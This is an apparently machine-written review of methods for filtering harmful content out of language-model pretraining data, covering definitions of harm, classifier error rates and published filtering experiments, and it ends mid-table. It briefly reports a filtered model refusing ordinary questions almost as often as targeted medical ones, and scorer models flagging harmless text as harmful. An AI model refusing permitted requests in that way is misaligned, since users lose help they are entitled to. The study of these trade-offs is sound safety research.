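# Filtering pretraining data for harmful content without a predefined definition of harm

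## How training text is filtered and where a definition of harm can enter

A large language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a collection of mostly web text that now contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). It includes text that developers may want to keep out, such as hate speech, sexual material or instructions for making weapons. Pretraining data filtering removes these documents before training starts, usually with a classifier, a smaller model that scores each document for harmfulness. The classifier's makers first define what counts as harmful, then collect examples that fit the definition.

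Written definitions of harm are hard to get right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists cultural bias in content moderation and the web's many languages among the difficulties of filtering, and adds that whether data is harmful depends on its context. Some methods therefore sort documents by a definition-free feature, meaning a measurable property that is not based on a statement of what is harmful or on examples of harmful content. Examples include a document's date and how easily a language model predicts its words. Most methods, however, still use a definition of harm in at least one step.

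### From web crawl to training corpus

Pretraining text usually comes from a web crawl. Common Crawl, a public archive, held around 250 billion pages in late 2023 and was growing by three to five billion a month, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). Developers extract the text from the pages, delete duplicates, discard what they judge to be low quality, and at some point remove content they consider unsafe.

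Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example. Beam is the AI developer's first open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Reflection began with 245 billion raw web pages from Common Crawl and commercial suppliers. It extracted the text and deleted exact copies, which left 97 billion documents. It then sorted these by domain (mathematics, code, science and engineering, other English text, other languages) and deleted near-duplicates within each group. Excluding the non-English text, near-duplicate removal cut 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion. Simple rules about features such as document length cut that to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers then cut it to 9.7 trillion, less than a tenth of the 111 trillion, before harm was considered.

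The same document covers safety filtering in one short paragraph. Reflection removed "not safe for work" material and scrubbed sensitive personal information, but left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work. The paragraph does not define unsafe material or give a threshold or error rate. Reflection does report error rates for its filter that discards blank pages from scanned documents, which wrongly removes 0.06% of good pages. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers often omit how much data they filtered and how much computation they used, which makes results hard to compare.

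### Why developers filter before training

A developer could instead train on everything and correct the model afterwards, by teaching it to refuse harmful requests or by trying to suppress particular knowledge. But Casper and colleagues explain that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove later. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can undo the correction with further training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for filtering on the grounds that nobody downstream can reactivate a capability the model never learned.

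O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment behind this argument in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full corpus and some on a corpus without text about dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and military uses). They then attacked the models by training them further on text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this attack for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. The models are also small by current standards, and the experiment covered only one field of knowledge.

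Results for other kinds of harm are less encouraging. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole scientific or engineering domains but does not give durable protection against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. They also cite a test on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss in which one implementation of filtering was ineffective. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between broad domains and narrow behaviours, as does *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because these reviews draw on overlapping studies and Casper co-wrote at least two of them, as well as *Deep Ignorance*.

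A mistake in early filtering may also go unnoticed until the end of a long training run, and the developer may then have to retrain the model from the beginning. The filtering itself can require little computation. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% as much as training did.

### A filter as a score plus a threshold

Albalak and colleagues describe every data selection method as having two parts. A utility function v(x) assigns a number to each document x, and a selection mechanism keeps or removes the document based on that number. If the mechanism needs a cutoff, the developer sets it, for example by keeping x only if v(x) is greater than 0.9.

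For harm, it is easier to reverse the scale. Let s(x) be a score that rises with suspicion and t a threshold, so that the filter removes a document x whenever s(x) ≥ t. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones et al., 2024) identifies the three usual kinds of toxicity filter as address lists, word lists and classifiers, and all three fit this form. With a list of blocked websites, s(x) is 1 if the document comes from a listed site and 0 otherwise. With a word list, s(x) is the number of listed words in the document, and t may be 1 or 2. With a classifier, s(x) is usually a probability. However, s(x) does not have to refer to harm, and a developer could use the document's age instead.

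### Four places where a definition can enter

A definition of harm can enter through the feature, the seed examples or labels, the threshold, or the test of success. In the filter of O'Brien and colleagues, it enters through all four. The feature is a count of suspect terms such as "pathogen". The seed examples are 24,453 documents that other researchers had already collected as biology a model should forget, and a language model generated the list of terms from them. The threshold is two terms in one document. The test of success is WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam that uses questions on dual-use biology as a proxy for knowledge that would help an attacker.

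A definition of harm is easiest to overlook in a feature, because the feature may be trivial to compute. Reflection computes several dozen signals for its web documents. Some, such as mean word length and the number of line breaks, have nothing to do with harm, but two others do. One counts words and phrases from a blocked list, which takes no judgement once somebody has decided what to list. The other records whether the website appears in UT1, a public blocklist that sorts sites into categories.

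Seed examples and labels can pass a definition of harm to a filter through several steps. Arnett and colleagues wanted to filter historical books and newspapers. Classifiers made for modern web text do badly on these, and one that they tried gave higher toxicity scores to text with many capital letters. They named five kinds of harm (four kinds of bias, and violence) and wrote a scale from 0, for text that mentions a stereotype or a violent act objectively, to 3, for text that openly promotes hatred or calls for violence. Annotators scored a handful of passages. The researchers then refined a prompt until a language model's scores agreed with the human ones, used it to label two million samples, and trained their own classifier on part of the result. The written scale still defines harm for the final classifier, although it was not part of the classifier's training data. Such labelling is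 also circular, because the labeller must already know what to remove.

The choice of threshold can introduce a definition even when the feature being measured doesn't depend on one. Reflection, for example, started from plain features such as document length when choosing its quality rules. A language model with a handwritten prompt scored a sample of documents from 0 to 4 for quality, and a search procedure looked for rules that would raise the average score of the remaining documents. Staff inspected the documents that each leading rule would remove, and sometimes moved its threshold. The length cutoff therefore depended on a view of quality, even though length itself does not. If a developer used a judge of harmfulness in the same way, the filter would depend on the judge's definition of harm. Fixing the cutoff in advance, for example at the oldest 5% of documents, would avoid this.

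A definition of harm is hardest to avoid when evaluating the filter, because any claim that the filter reduced harm needs some measure of harm, such as the WMDP-Bio benchmark or a classifier that scores the trained model's output. The definition behind that measure stays outside the filter if developers only report the result, but it becomes part of the method if they use the result to choose between features or adjust a threshold.

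There is little dispute about how to define harm for a few kinds of content. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that developers share filters for child sexual abuse material and bioweapon protocols because no developer gains from having either in its corpus. The case for avoiding a definition is stronger for hate speech and for science with both peaceful and dangerous uses.

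### Harmful text and harmful training effects

"Harmful" has two senses in this literature, and a filter built for one may miss the other. Text can be harmful to read or use, such as a racist pamphlet or a recipe for a nerve agent. It can also make a model behave harmfully after training, regardless of what readers think of it. The recipe is probably harmful in both senses. Virology papers are ordinary science to their readers, but Bengio and colleagues note that a model trained on them may give better help with dangerous biology.

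It is an open question how closely the harmfulness of a document's content matches its harmful effect on a model trained on it. Casper and colleagues ask whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that a filter has approved, and point to evidence that models can piece together general knowledge from information spread over many documents. A filter that examines one document at a time would miss this. A filter may also remove offensive text that would have had little effect on the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* states that research has not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. Methods that score a document by its effect on the trained model target the second kind of harm directly, but their users still have to specify which behaviour they want less of.

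### Counting what a filter removes and what it leaves

Four quantities describe how well a filter works, whichever sense of harm is used. Prevalence, p, is the share of documents in the corpus that are harmful. Recall, r, is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless documents that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful.

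In a corpus of N documents, pN are harmful and (1 − p)N are harmless. The filter removes prN of the harmful ones and (1 − p)fN of the harmless ones, so that

precision = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f].

Of the harmful documents, p(1 − r)N remain. Dividing them by all the documents that remain gives the harmful share after filtering:

p(1 − r) / [1 − pr − (1 − p)f].

The share of harmful documents matters more than their number if the developer replaces the text that filtering removes. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens, repeating some of the remaining text where filtering had shortened the corpus.

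Take 1,000,000 documents with a prevalence of 1%, and a filter with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 8,000 | 49,500 | 57,500 |
| Remaining | 2,000 | 940,500 | 942,500 |

If 1% of documents are harmful, a filter that removes 80% of them and 5% of the harmless ones lowers the harmful share to 0.21%. But its precision is only 13.9%, meaning it removes about six harmless documents for every harmful one, because harmless documents are far more common. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same filter would have a precision of 1.6%. Low prevalence is realistic for severe material. In the historical collections that Arnett and colleagues labelled, texts with the highest toxicity score made up between 0 and 3%.

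A lower false-positive rate improves precision more than higher recall can. If the filter in the example matched the 0.06% rate that Reflection reports for blank pages, it would remove 594 harmless documents instead of 49,500, and precision would rise to 93%. A filter for harm is unlikely to come close to that rate, because people agree less on what is harmful than on what a blank page is.

If the feature is unrelated to harm, such as the last digit of a document's serial number, the filter removes the same fraction of harmful and harmless documents, so r = f. The denominator of the second formula becomes 1 − r, which cancels with the same factor in the numerator, and the harmful share after filtering is still p. With r and f both at 5%, the filter in the example removes 50,000 documents, of which 500 are harmful, and leaves 9,500 harmful documents among 950,000, which is still 1%.

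A definition-free filter therefore lowers the harmful share of the corpus only if its feature correlates with harm, meaning r exceeds f. If r is smaller than f, the share rises: in the example, a feature that catches 2% of harmful documents and 5% of harmless ones would raise it to 1.03%. The feature alone doesn't show whether r exceeds f, so someone has to estimate both on a sample of documents sorted into harmful and harmless, and that sorting requires a definition of harm.

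## Filters trained on labelled harm

Developers who filter for harm with a trained classifier follow much the same procedure:

1. Write a definition of harmful content.
2. Have people or a large language model label a sample of documents by that definition.
3. Train a small, cheap classifier to reproduce the labels.
4. Score every document in the corpus with the classifier.
5. Choose a threshold and remove the documents that score above it.
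6. Train a language model from scratch on the remaining text.
7. Test that model for the unwanted ability and for the abilities worth keeping, and compare it with a model trained on unfiltered text.

Using a large language model to apply the written definition to every document in a corpus costs too much, so developers have it label a sample and train a much smaller model to imitate it. Training a new language model on the filtered data is also expensive, and some studies skip this step. Their results measure how well a filter reproduces its labels, but not whether filtering makes a language model safer.

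### From a definition to a classifier

In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft divided harm into five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. In each category, a page is safe, topical or toxic. A topical page discusses a harmful subject without promoting it. For example, a tutorial on ethical hacking is topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic. The researchers added the topical label to keep pages such as articles on suicide prevention, which a word list might remove.

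Two in-house experts labelled 491 web pages by this scheme. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers then refined a prompt for GPT-4 Omni, a large OpenAI model, and used it to label three million pages from Common Crawl and two corpora derived from it, C4 and FineWeb. They trained HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters, on about 250,000 of these pages. It assigns each page a separate label for each category.

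The table shows error rates for the toxic label. The prompt's error rates are measured against the experts' labels, and HarmFormer's are measured against the prompt's labels.

| Category | Prompt: precision | Prompt: recall | HarmFormer: precision | HarmFormer: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
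| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Toxic in any category | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

HarmFormer does well on sexual content and badly on hate and violence, where it finds only 44% of the pages that the prompt labelled toxic. Its recall against the experts' judgement could be lower still, because the prompt missed 39% of the pages they considered toxic. Mendu and colleagues found that most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that report a hateful or violent incident without endorsing it. The prompt makes the same mistake, so HarmFormer probably learned part of it from its labels. The prompt's figures for self-inflicted harm are less certain, because the experts found only 12 toxic pages of that kind.

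The same written definition also gave different results with different models. The prompt found 79% of the toxic pages with GPT-4 Omni, 55% with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and 23% with Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model. The researchers had tuned the wording to GPT-4 Omni, so a developer who uses the prompt with another model gets a different filter.

HarmFormer's precision would also be lower on an ordinary corpus than in the table, because the researchers discarded most of the safe pages before training and testing it, which raised the share of harmful pages in the test set. The prompt had labelled 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages toxic, and only 0.2% toxic for hate and violence. Topical pages made up 10.6% of the FineWeb sample and toxic pages 3.9%, so a filter that cannot distinguish them would remove almost three topical pages for each toxic one.

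In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a severity scale instead. They describe having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score FineWeb pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and give a short reason for each score, although the abstract names GPT-4 and another passage mentions expert labels. They then combined two classifiers: a seven-billion-parameter language model that followed the same scoring instructions, and a smaller model fine-tuned on the labels. Each page received the higher of the two scores, because the researchers cared most about not missing unsafe text. As a result, the combined filter gave too many safe pages a score above 0. The researchers measured its errors by severity, not by type of harm.

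Some of the other models tested as scorers misread harmless text. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The article had jokingly described the sun as a glowing ball that sends out radiation.

### Anthropic's experiment with weapons knowledge

Anthropic carried out the whole procedure for a narrower kind of harm. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They defined harmful content with a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to flag, and compared several ways of scoring documents.

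| Method | How it scores a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled harmful and harmless text, judges the document |
| Prompted classifier (two versions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, checks the document against a constitution |
| Holdout loss (two versions) | The score depends on how much better a model specialised in harmful text predicts the document than an ordinary model does |
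| FastText | A very cheap classifier uses words and word pairs learned from labelled text |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely the document mentions names from a list of harmful ones |

Each of these methods needs a definition of harm or a set of harmful examples. Holdout loss, for instance, scores a document by how predictable it is, but someone has to choose the harmful text for the specialised model.

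The researchers had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they generated some. For harmless documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam. For harmful ones, a version of the same model that does not refuse requests answered questions from WMDP, the exam that includes WMDP-Bio. The prompted classifier had the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The researchers ran the fine-tuned classifier on the whole corpus because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to use at that scale.

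They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool, so that both models saw the same number of examples. The harmful test consisted of multiple-choice questions from WMDP, where guessing at random gives 25%. At the threshold they selected, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. The researchers describe this as a 33% relative reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance:

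(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8, so filtering removed a third of that margin. As a share of the raw score, the fall is about 9%. Measuring from chance is reasonable because random guessing would get a quarter of the questions right, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. If the two uncertainties are independent standard errors, the relative reduction could easily be anywhere from 28% to 39%.

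The filtered model showed no significant loss on general knowledge, ordinary science, prose or code. Mathematics results were noisy, improving at some thresholds and worsening at others. However, the unfiltered model also scored low on weapons knowledge, so the experiment cannot show how filtering would affect a model with a high score.

The researchers also tested two additions to the fine-tuned classifier. Also using the list of harmful names to flag documents made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of those documents. Adding the prompted classifier, which had the best F1 score, as a second step made the filter ineffective. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered text.

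Chen and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. Real pretraining documents may differ from the synthetic ones they used to test the classifiers. The definition of harm may also be too nuanced to convey in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from labelled examples. The first explanation is plausible because both halves of the test set consisted of a Claude model's answers to exam questions, and telling such answers apart is easier than finding a few useful paragraphs in a long forum thread. The researchers inspected some real documents that the filter had flagged and found that they matched the intended content. This checked the filter's precision but could not measure how much harmful text it had missed.

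For future work, they suggest filtering without a data classifier, for example with influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributes to a model's behaviour. They would use these to find the documents that most improve performance on tests of harmful capability, so the definition of harm would come from the tests.

### Deep Ignorance: a word list and a second opinion

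O'Brien and colleagues also added a second stage to a filter, with better results. Their first stage was the word list described in the previous section. They used Llama 3.3 70B to extract the terms and check that each one was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if papers on dual-use biology accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, including fairly harmless ones such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

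Documents that the word list flagged could go to the second stage, a fine-tuned version of the small language model ModernBERT. Its training data were more varied than Anthropic's synthetic test set. They included papers that experts had sorted into dual-use and general biology, versions of these papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and tens of thousands of web documents that Llama had labelled. The researchers added the web documents because a classifier trained only on scientific papers might fail on other kinds of text.

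The researchers trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. For the two filtered models in the main experiments, they filtered the first 500 billion tokens with the word list alone. They filtered the last 50 billion with the word list alone for one model and with both stages of the filter for the other. They tried the remaining combinations separately.

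The table gives scores on two versions of WMDP-Bio, where lower is better and chance is 25%, and the average score on four general tests.

| Filter, first 500 billion tokens | Filter, last 50 billion tokens | Multiple choice | Cloze | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
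| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

In the cloze version, the researchers measure how probable the model finds each of the four answers separately and count the most probable one as its choice. All the filtered models fell roughly to chance on this version, but they kept some of their advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice version. By Anthropic's measure, the word list alone reduced the part of the score above chance by 42%, and using both stages at the end reduced it by 50%. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 33%, because the models and the questions differ.

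Many WMDP-Bio questions can be guessed from their answer options. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models could all answer the same 405 questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed these questions, leaving 868. A model that retains some skill at spotting likely answers will score above 25% even if it knows no biology, which may explain part of the difference between the multiple-choice and cloze results.

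Filtering had little effect on general ability. The highest-scoring filtered model in the table averaged 1.8 points more than the unfiltered model, but nearly all of that gain came from a single reading comprehension test, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. The filtered models also resisted later fine-tuning on the biology that had been filtered out.

The word list alone removed 8.42% of documents from the first stage of training and 9.36% from the last. Adding ModernBERT reduced the share removed from the last stage to 4.96%, even though the threshold was very low. The filter removed a document if the classifier gave any part of it a probability of at least about 1% of being dual-use biology. At a threshold of 50%, the word list and classifier together would have removed only 0.94% of documents from the first stage and 2.02% from the last. The researchers released a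 model trained on data filtered at the 50% threshold but did not include it in their main experiments.

On a test set of labelled papers and web documents, the word list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. On the papers alone, precision was 58%. Over a third of the test set was dual-use biology, and the rest included many biology papers and web pages that contained listed terms. Neither precision figure applies to the training corpus, which has far less dual-use biology but also far fewer other documents that resemble it. The shares of documents removed give a rough estimate for the corpus. If the documents that ModernBERT flags at the 50% threshold are exactly the dual-use biology documents, about one in nine of the documents that the word list removed from the first stage was dual-use biology (0.94 out of 8.42).

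This low precision was partly intentional, because the researchers preferred removing too much to missing harmful documents. It did little damage in their tests, but they caution that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests do not detect. General exams might not reveal a loss of vaccine knowledge, for example.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Much of the harmless text that a filter removes is in documents that contain only a little unwanted material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove only that material. Even small fragments can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that picked up basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. A filter that removes whole documents would have to discard all of those documents to prevent this.

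The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for harmful knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which were too small to show dangerous abilities. They tested two ways of filtering tokens. In loss masking, the model reads a medical token but does not learn to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

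Labelling individual tokens by hand would be laborious, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down the internal activity of a language model into many separate features. Ideally each feature responds to one recognisable subject. The labelling worked as follows:

1. One language model wrote a description of each feature in a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, and another decided whether the description was medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical ones.
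2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, at four standard deviations or more above their average.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. In "insert the catheter", for example, all three words should count as medical.

The autoencoder learned its features without labels, so they do not depend on a definition of medicine. A model applies that definition when it sorts the features' descriptions into medical and non-medical. Since running the autoencoder on a whole corpus would take too much compute, the researchers used labels derived from it to train a 224-million-parameter classifier. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a larger general-purpose model.

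The comparison of token and document filtering used models with 521 million parameters, trained at a range of thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. The document classifier had the higher F1 score, 0.941, although the two classifiers' scores measure different tasks. A document classifier can classify nearly every document correctly and still discard much harmless text, because it has to keep or remove each document whole.

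For the largest model, token removal produced a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000-fold. The researchers estimated that an unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computation spent on the filtered model to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown from document filtering was about 30-fold. For both methods, it increased with model size.

The figure of 7,000 needs some caution because the models covered only about two orders of magnitude of computation, and it appears to come from extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one trained. It also measures the prediction of medical text, which the filter targets directly. However, other tests also suggest that filtering weakened the models' medical abilities. The largest models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two medical exams, and those trained with token filtering answered ordinary health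 questions correctly much less often. Their performance fell slightly on biology questions but not on other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also tested how accurate the labels need to be. When they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most damage. A poor classifier can still make a useful filter if the developer lowers the threshold so that it removes nearly all the unwanted text, along with plenty of harmless text. A large enough model can then learn the wanted subjects from what is left. But in the experiments this strict filtering reduced performance on other subjects, so its success depends on having a lot of spare computation.

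Imprecise labels hurt token classifiers less than document classifiers. When the researchers gave every token its document's label, the resulting token classifier was only slightly worse than one trained on labels for individual tokens. In another test, they trained larger classifiers on labels from a weaker one, and only the token classifier outperformed the classifier that supplied its labels. This matters for real harms because accurate labels for individual tokens may be unavailable. Medicine has a distinctive vocabulary, and the line between medicine and biology may be easier to draw than the line between safe and dangerous virology.

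### Filtering for harm in general

Weapons knowledge, dual-use biology and medicine are all bodies of facts. Maini and colleagues filtered for harm in a much broader sense and found that filtering alone made their model less safe. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and then taught them to refuse harmful requests, after which all the models seemed safe. Because even harmless training can weaken refusals, they then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model complies with.

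The model trained only on pages with a safety score of 0 had an attack success rate of 43.8%, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on unfiltered text. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. Rewriting unsafe pages worked better than leaving them out. Adding moderately unsafe pages rewritten to explain their risks lowered the rate to 33.6%. Dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and educational texts about why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. All of these additions depended on the safety scores, which determined which pages to rewrite and how.

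O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation for why their own results differ. Precise scientific facts come from few documents, so a filter can keep a model from learning them. A model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime from ordinary text, because neither needs precise knowledge. Seeing bad examples may even help the model recognise what it should refuse.

Rathi and Radford's refusal tests partly fit this explanation. They taught their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. Models trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. Rathi and Radford think that such a model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are toxic in context. But the model trained with document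 filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so removing knowledge does not always make refusals easier to teach. The experiments also differ in model size, training text and tests, and any of these could explain some of the disagreement.

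## The circularity of labelling what to remove

The filters in the previous section needed labelled documents twice, once to build the filter and once to test it. A developer who sorts documents by date or length can build a filter without labels, but testing it is harder, as the following argument shows:

1. A filter lowers the harmful share of a corpus only if its score correlates with harm.
2. To know that the score correlates with harm, someone has to label a sample of documents as harmful or harmless.
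3. To label documents, someone needs a criterion of harm.
4. Therefore, nobody can show that a filter works without defining harm at some point.

The argument holds if "defining harm" means only judging what is harmful. It does not show that anyone needs a written definition, or that the judgement has to affect which documents the filter removes.

### How far the argument holds

The first premise follows from arithmetic, because filtering on a score unrelated to harm leaves the harmful share of the data unchanged. But Maini and colleagues found that lowering that share does not guarantee a safer model, so a developer who cares mainly about the model's behaviour needs a score that correlates with the harmful effects of training on the data.

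A filter can also reduce harmful content without anyone measuring the effect, as a spam filter would if it happened to remove most pornography. But an expected correlation may not exist. Some developers keep only text that resembles respected sources, which may remove harmful text at a lower rate than other text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested two such quality filters on web text that mentions named people. The filter that favoured text resembling Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences, but less than 10% of the harmful ones. The other favoured text resembling OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended, and removed 45% of sentences but 31% of the harmful ones. In both cases, deleting the same number of sentences at random would have removed more of the harmful ones. The researchers counted a sentence as harmful if a word list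 or toxicity classifier flagged it, so their result depends on what those other filters treat as harmful.

People can label harmful text without a written rule. They can often recognise a threat without being able to define one, and a developer could use posts that forum moderators have deleted as examples. A developer could also skip document labels, train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, and compare how they behave. Someone must still judge which behaviour is harmful, but that may be easier than judging documents. People might agree that a model should not help someone make a nerve agent while disagreeing about which chemistry papers to remove.

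Developers can also test a filter against groups of people who disagree about what is harmful. Suppose a filter removes 5% of all documents, and three groups label the same sample. If the filter removes 30% of the documents that the first group considers harmful, 20% for the second and 12% for the third, it lowers the share of harmful documents by every group's standard, because all three figures are above 5%, and nobody has to decide which group is right. If one of the figures were 3%, the filter would raise the harmful share by that group's standard, and the developer would have to decide how much this matters.

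Testing a filter usually takes fewer labels than training one, but harmful documents are rare. If 1% of documents are harmful, annotators have to read about 10,000 random documents to find 100 harmful ones. At 0.1%, they have to read 100,000. Researchers often reduce this reading by using a classifier to find documents that are likely to be harmful. However, the sample will then rarely include kinds of harm that the classifier does not detect, so the test may miss the same documents as the filter.

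### Labels depend on who does the labelling

A classifier trained on people's ratings also learns their views about what is harmful. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured how much these views differ in the United States. They asked 641 people to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing. The participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including the Modern Racism Scale, which measures racist beliefs through questions about denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

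The table shows how these beliefs correlated with ratings of the anti-Black posts. A negative number means people who held the belief more strongly tended to give lower ratings.

| Belief or attitude | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

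Scores for racist beliefs had a correlation of −0.57 with people's average racism ratings, so they account statistically for about a third of the variation in those ratings. Race made less difference. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59.

The pattern was different for other kinds of text. People with traditional values found swearing more offensive. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative participants rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in their ratings of these posts. A developer therefore cannot correct for annotators' views by making all the labels stricter or more lenient, because the same annotators may be lenient about one kind of text and strict about another.

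The study probably overstates how much labels vary in practice, because Sap and colleagues asked participants for personal reactions and gave them no definition. Detailed instructions may reduce disagreement, but the researchers note that in some datasets, annotators given such instructions still labelled African American English as toxic too often.

A label chosen by majority vote still depends on who the annotators are. Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B find a post offensive. If four fifths of the annotators come from group A, 62% of all annotators will call the post offensive, and that becomes its label. If only one fifth come from group A, 38% will, and the post will be labelled not offensive.

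In a pilot study, Sap and colleagues also tested whether such views are reflected in the scores of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. This is weak evidence that the classifier's scores reflect one group's views, because both correlations are low and the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

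Classifiers disagree considerably about what to flag. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared Perspective with profanity-check, which the makers of the Pile corpus used for filtering, and a FastText classifier similar to one used for the Dolma corpus. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and FastText 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText did. Some disagreement is unsurprising because hate speech need not contain profanity. But all three tools are described as toxicity classifiers, and a developer who chooses among them is also choosing which kind of harm to remove.

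### Using one classifier as both filter and judge

If a developer filters a corpus with a classifier and then scores the remaining documents with the same classifier and threshold, the classifier will flag none of them, however many harmful documents it missed the first time. Using the classifier to score text written by a model trained on the filtered corpus is more informative, because the classifier has not already approved that text, but it may still make the same kinds of mistake.

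In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind compared this kind of test with human ratings. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the C4 corpus after removing documents that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective. They filtered with Perspective because it most closely matched their automatic test, which also used Perspective. In that test, each model wrote 25 short passages for each prompt, and the researchers counted how often at least one scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

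| Threshold for removal | Documents kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional filtering | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
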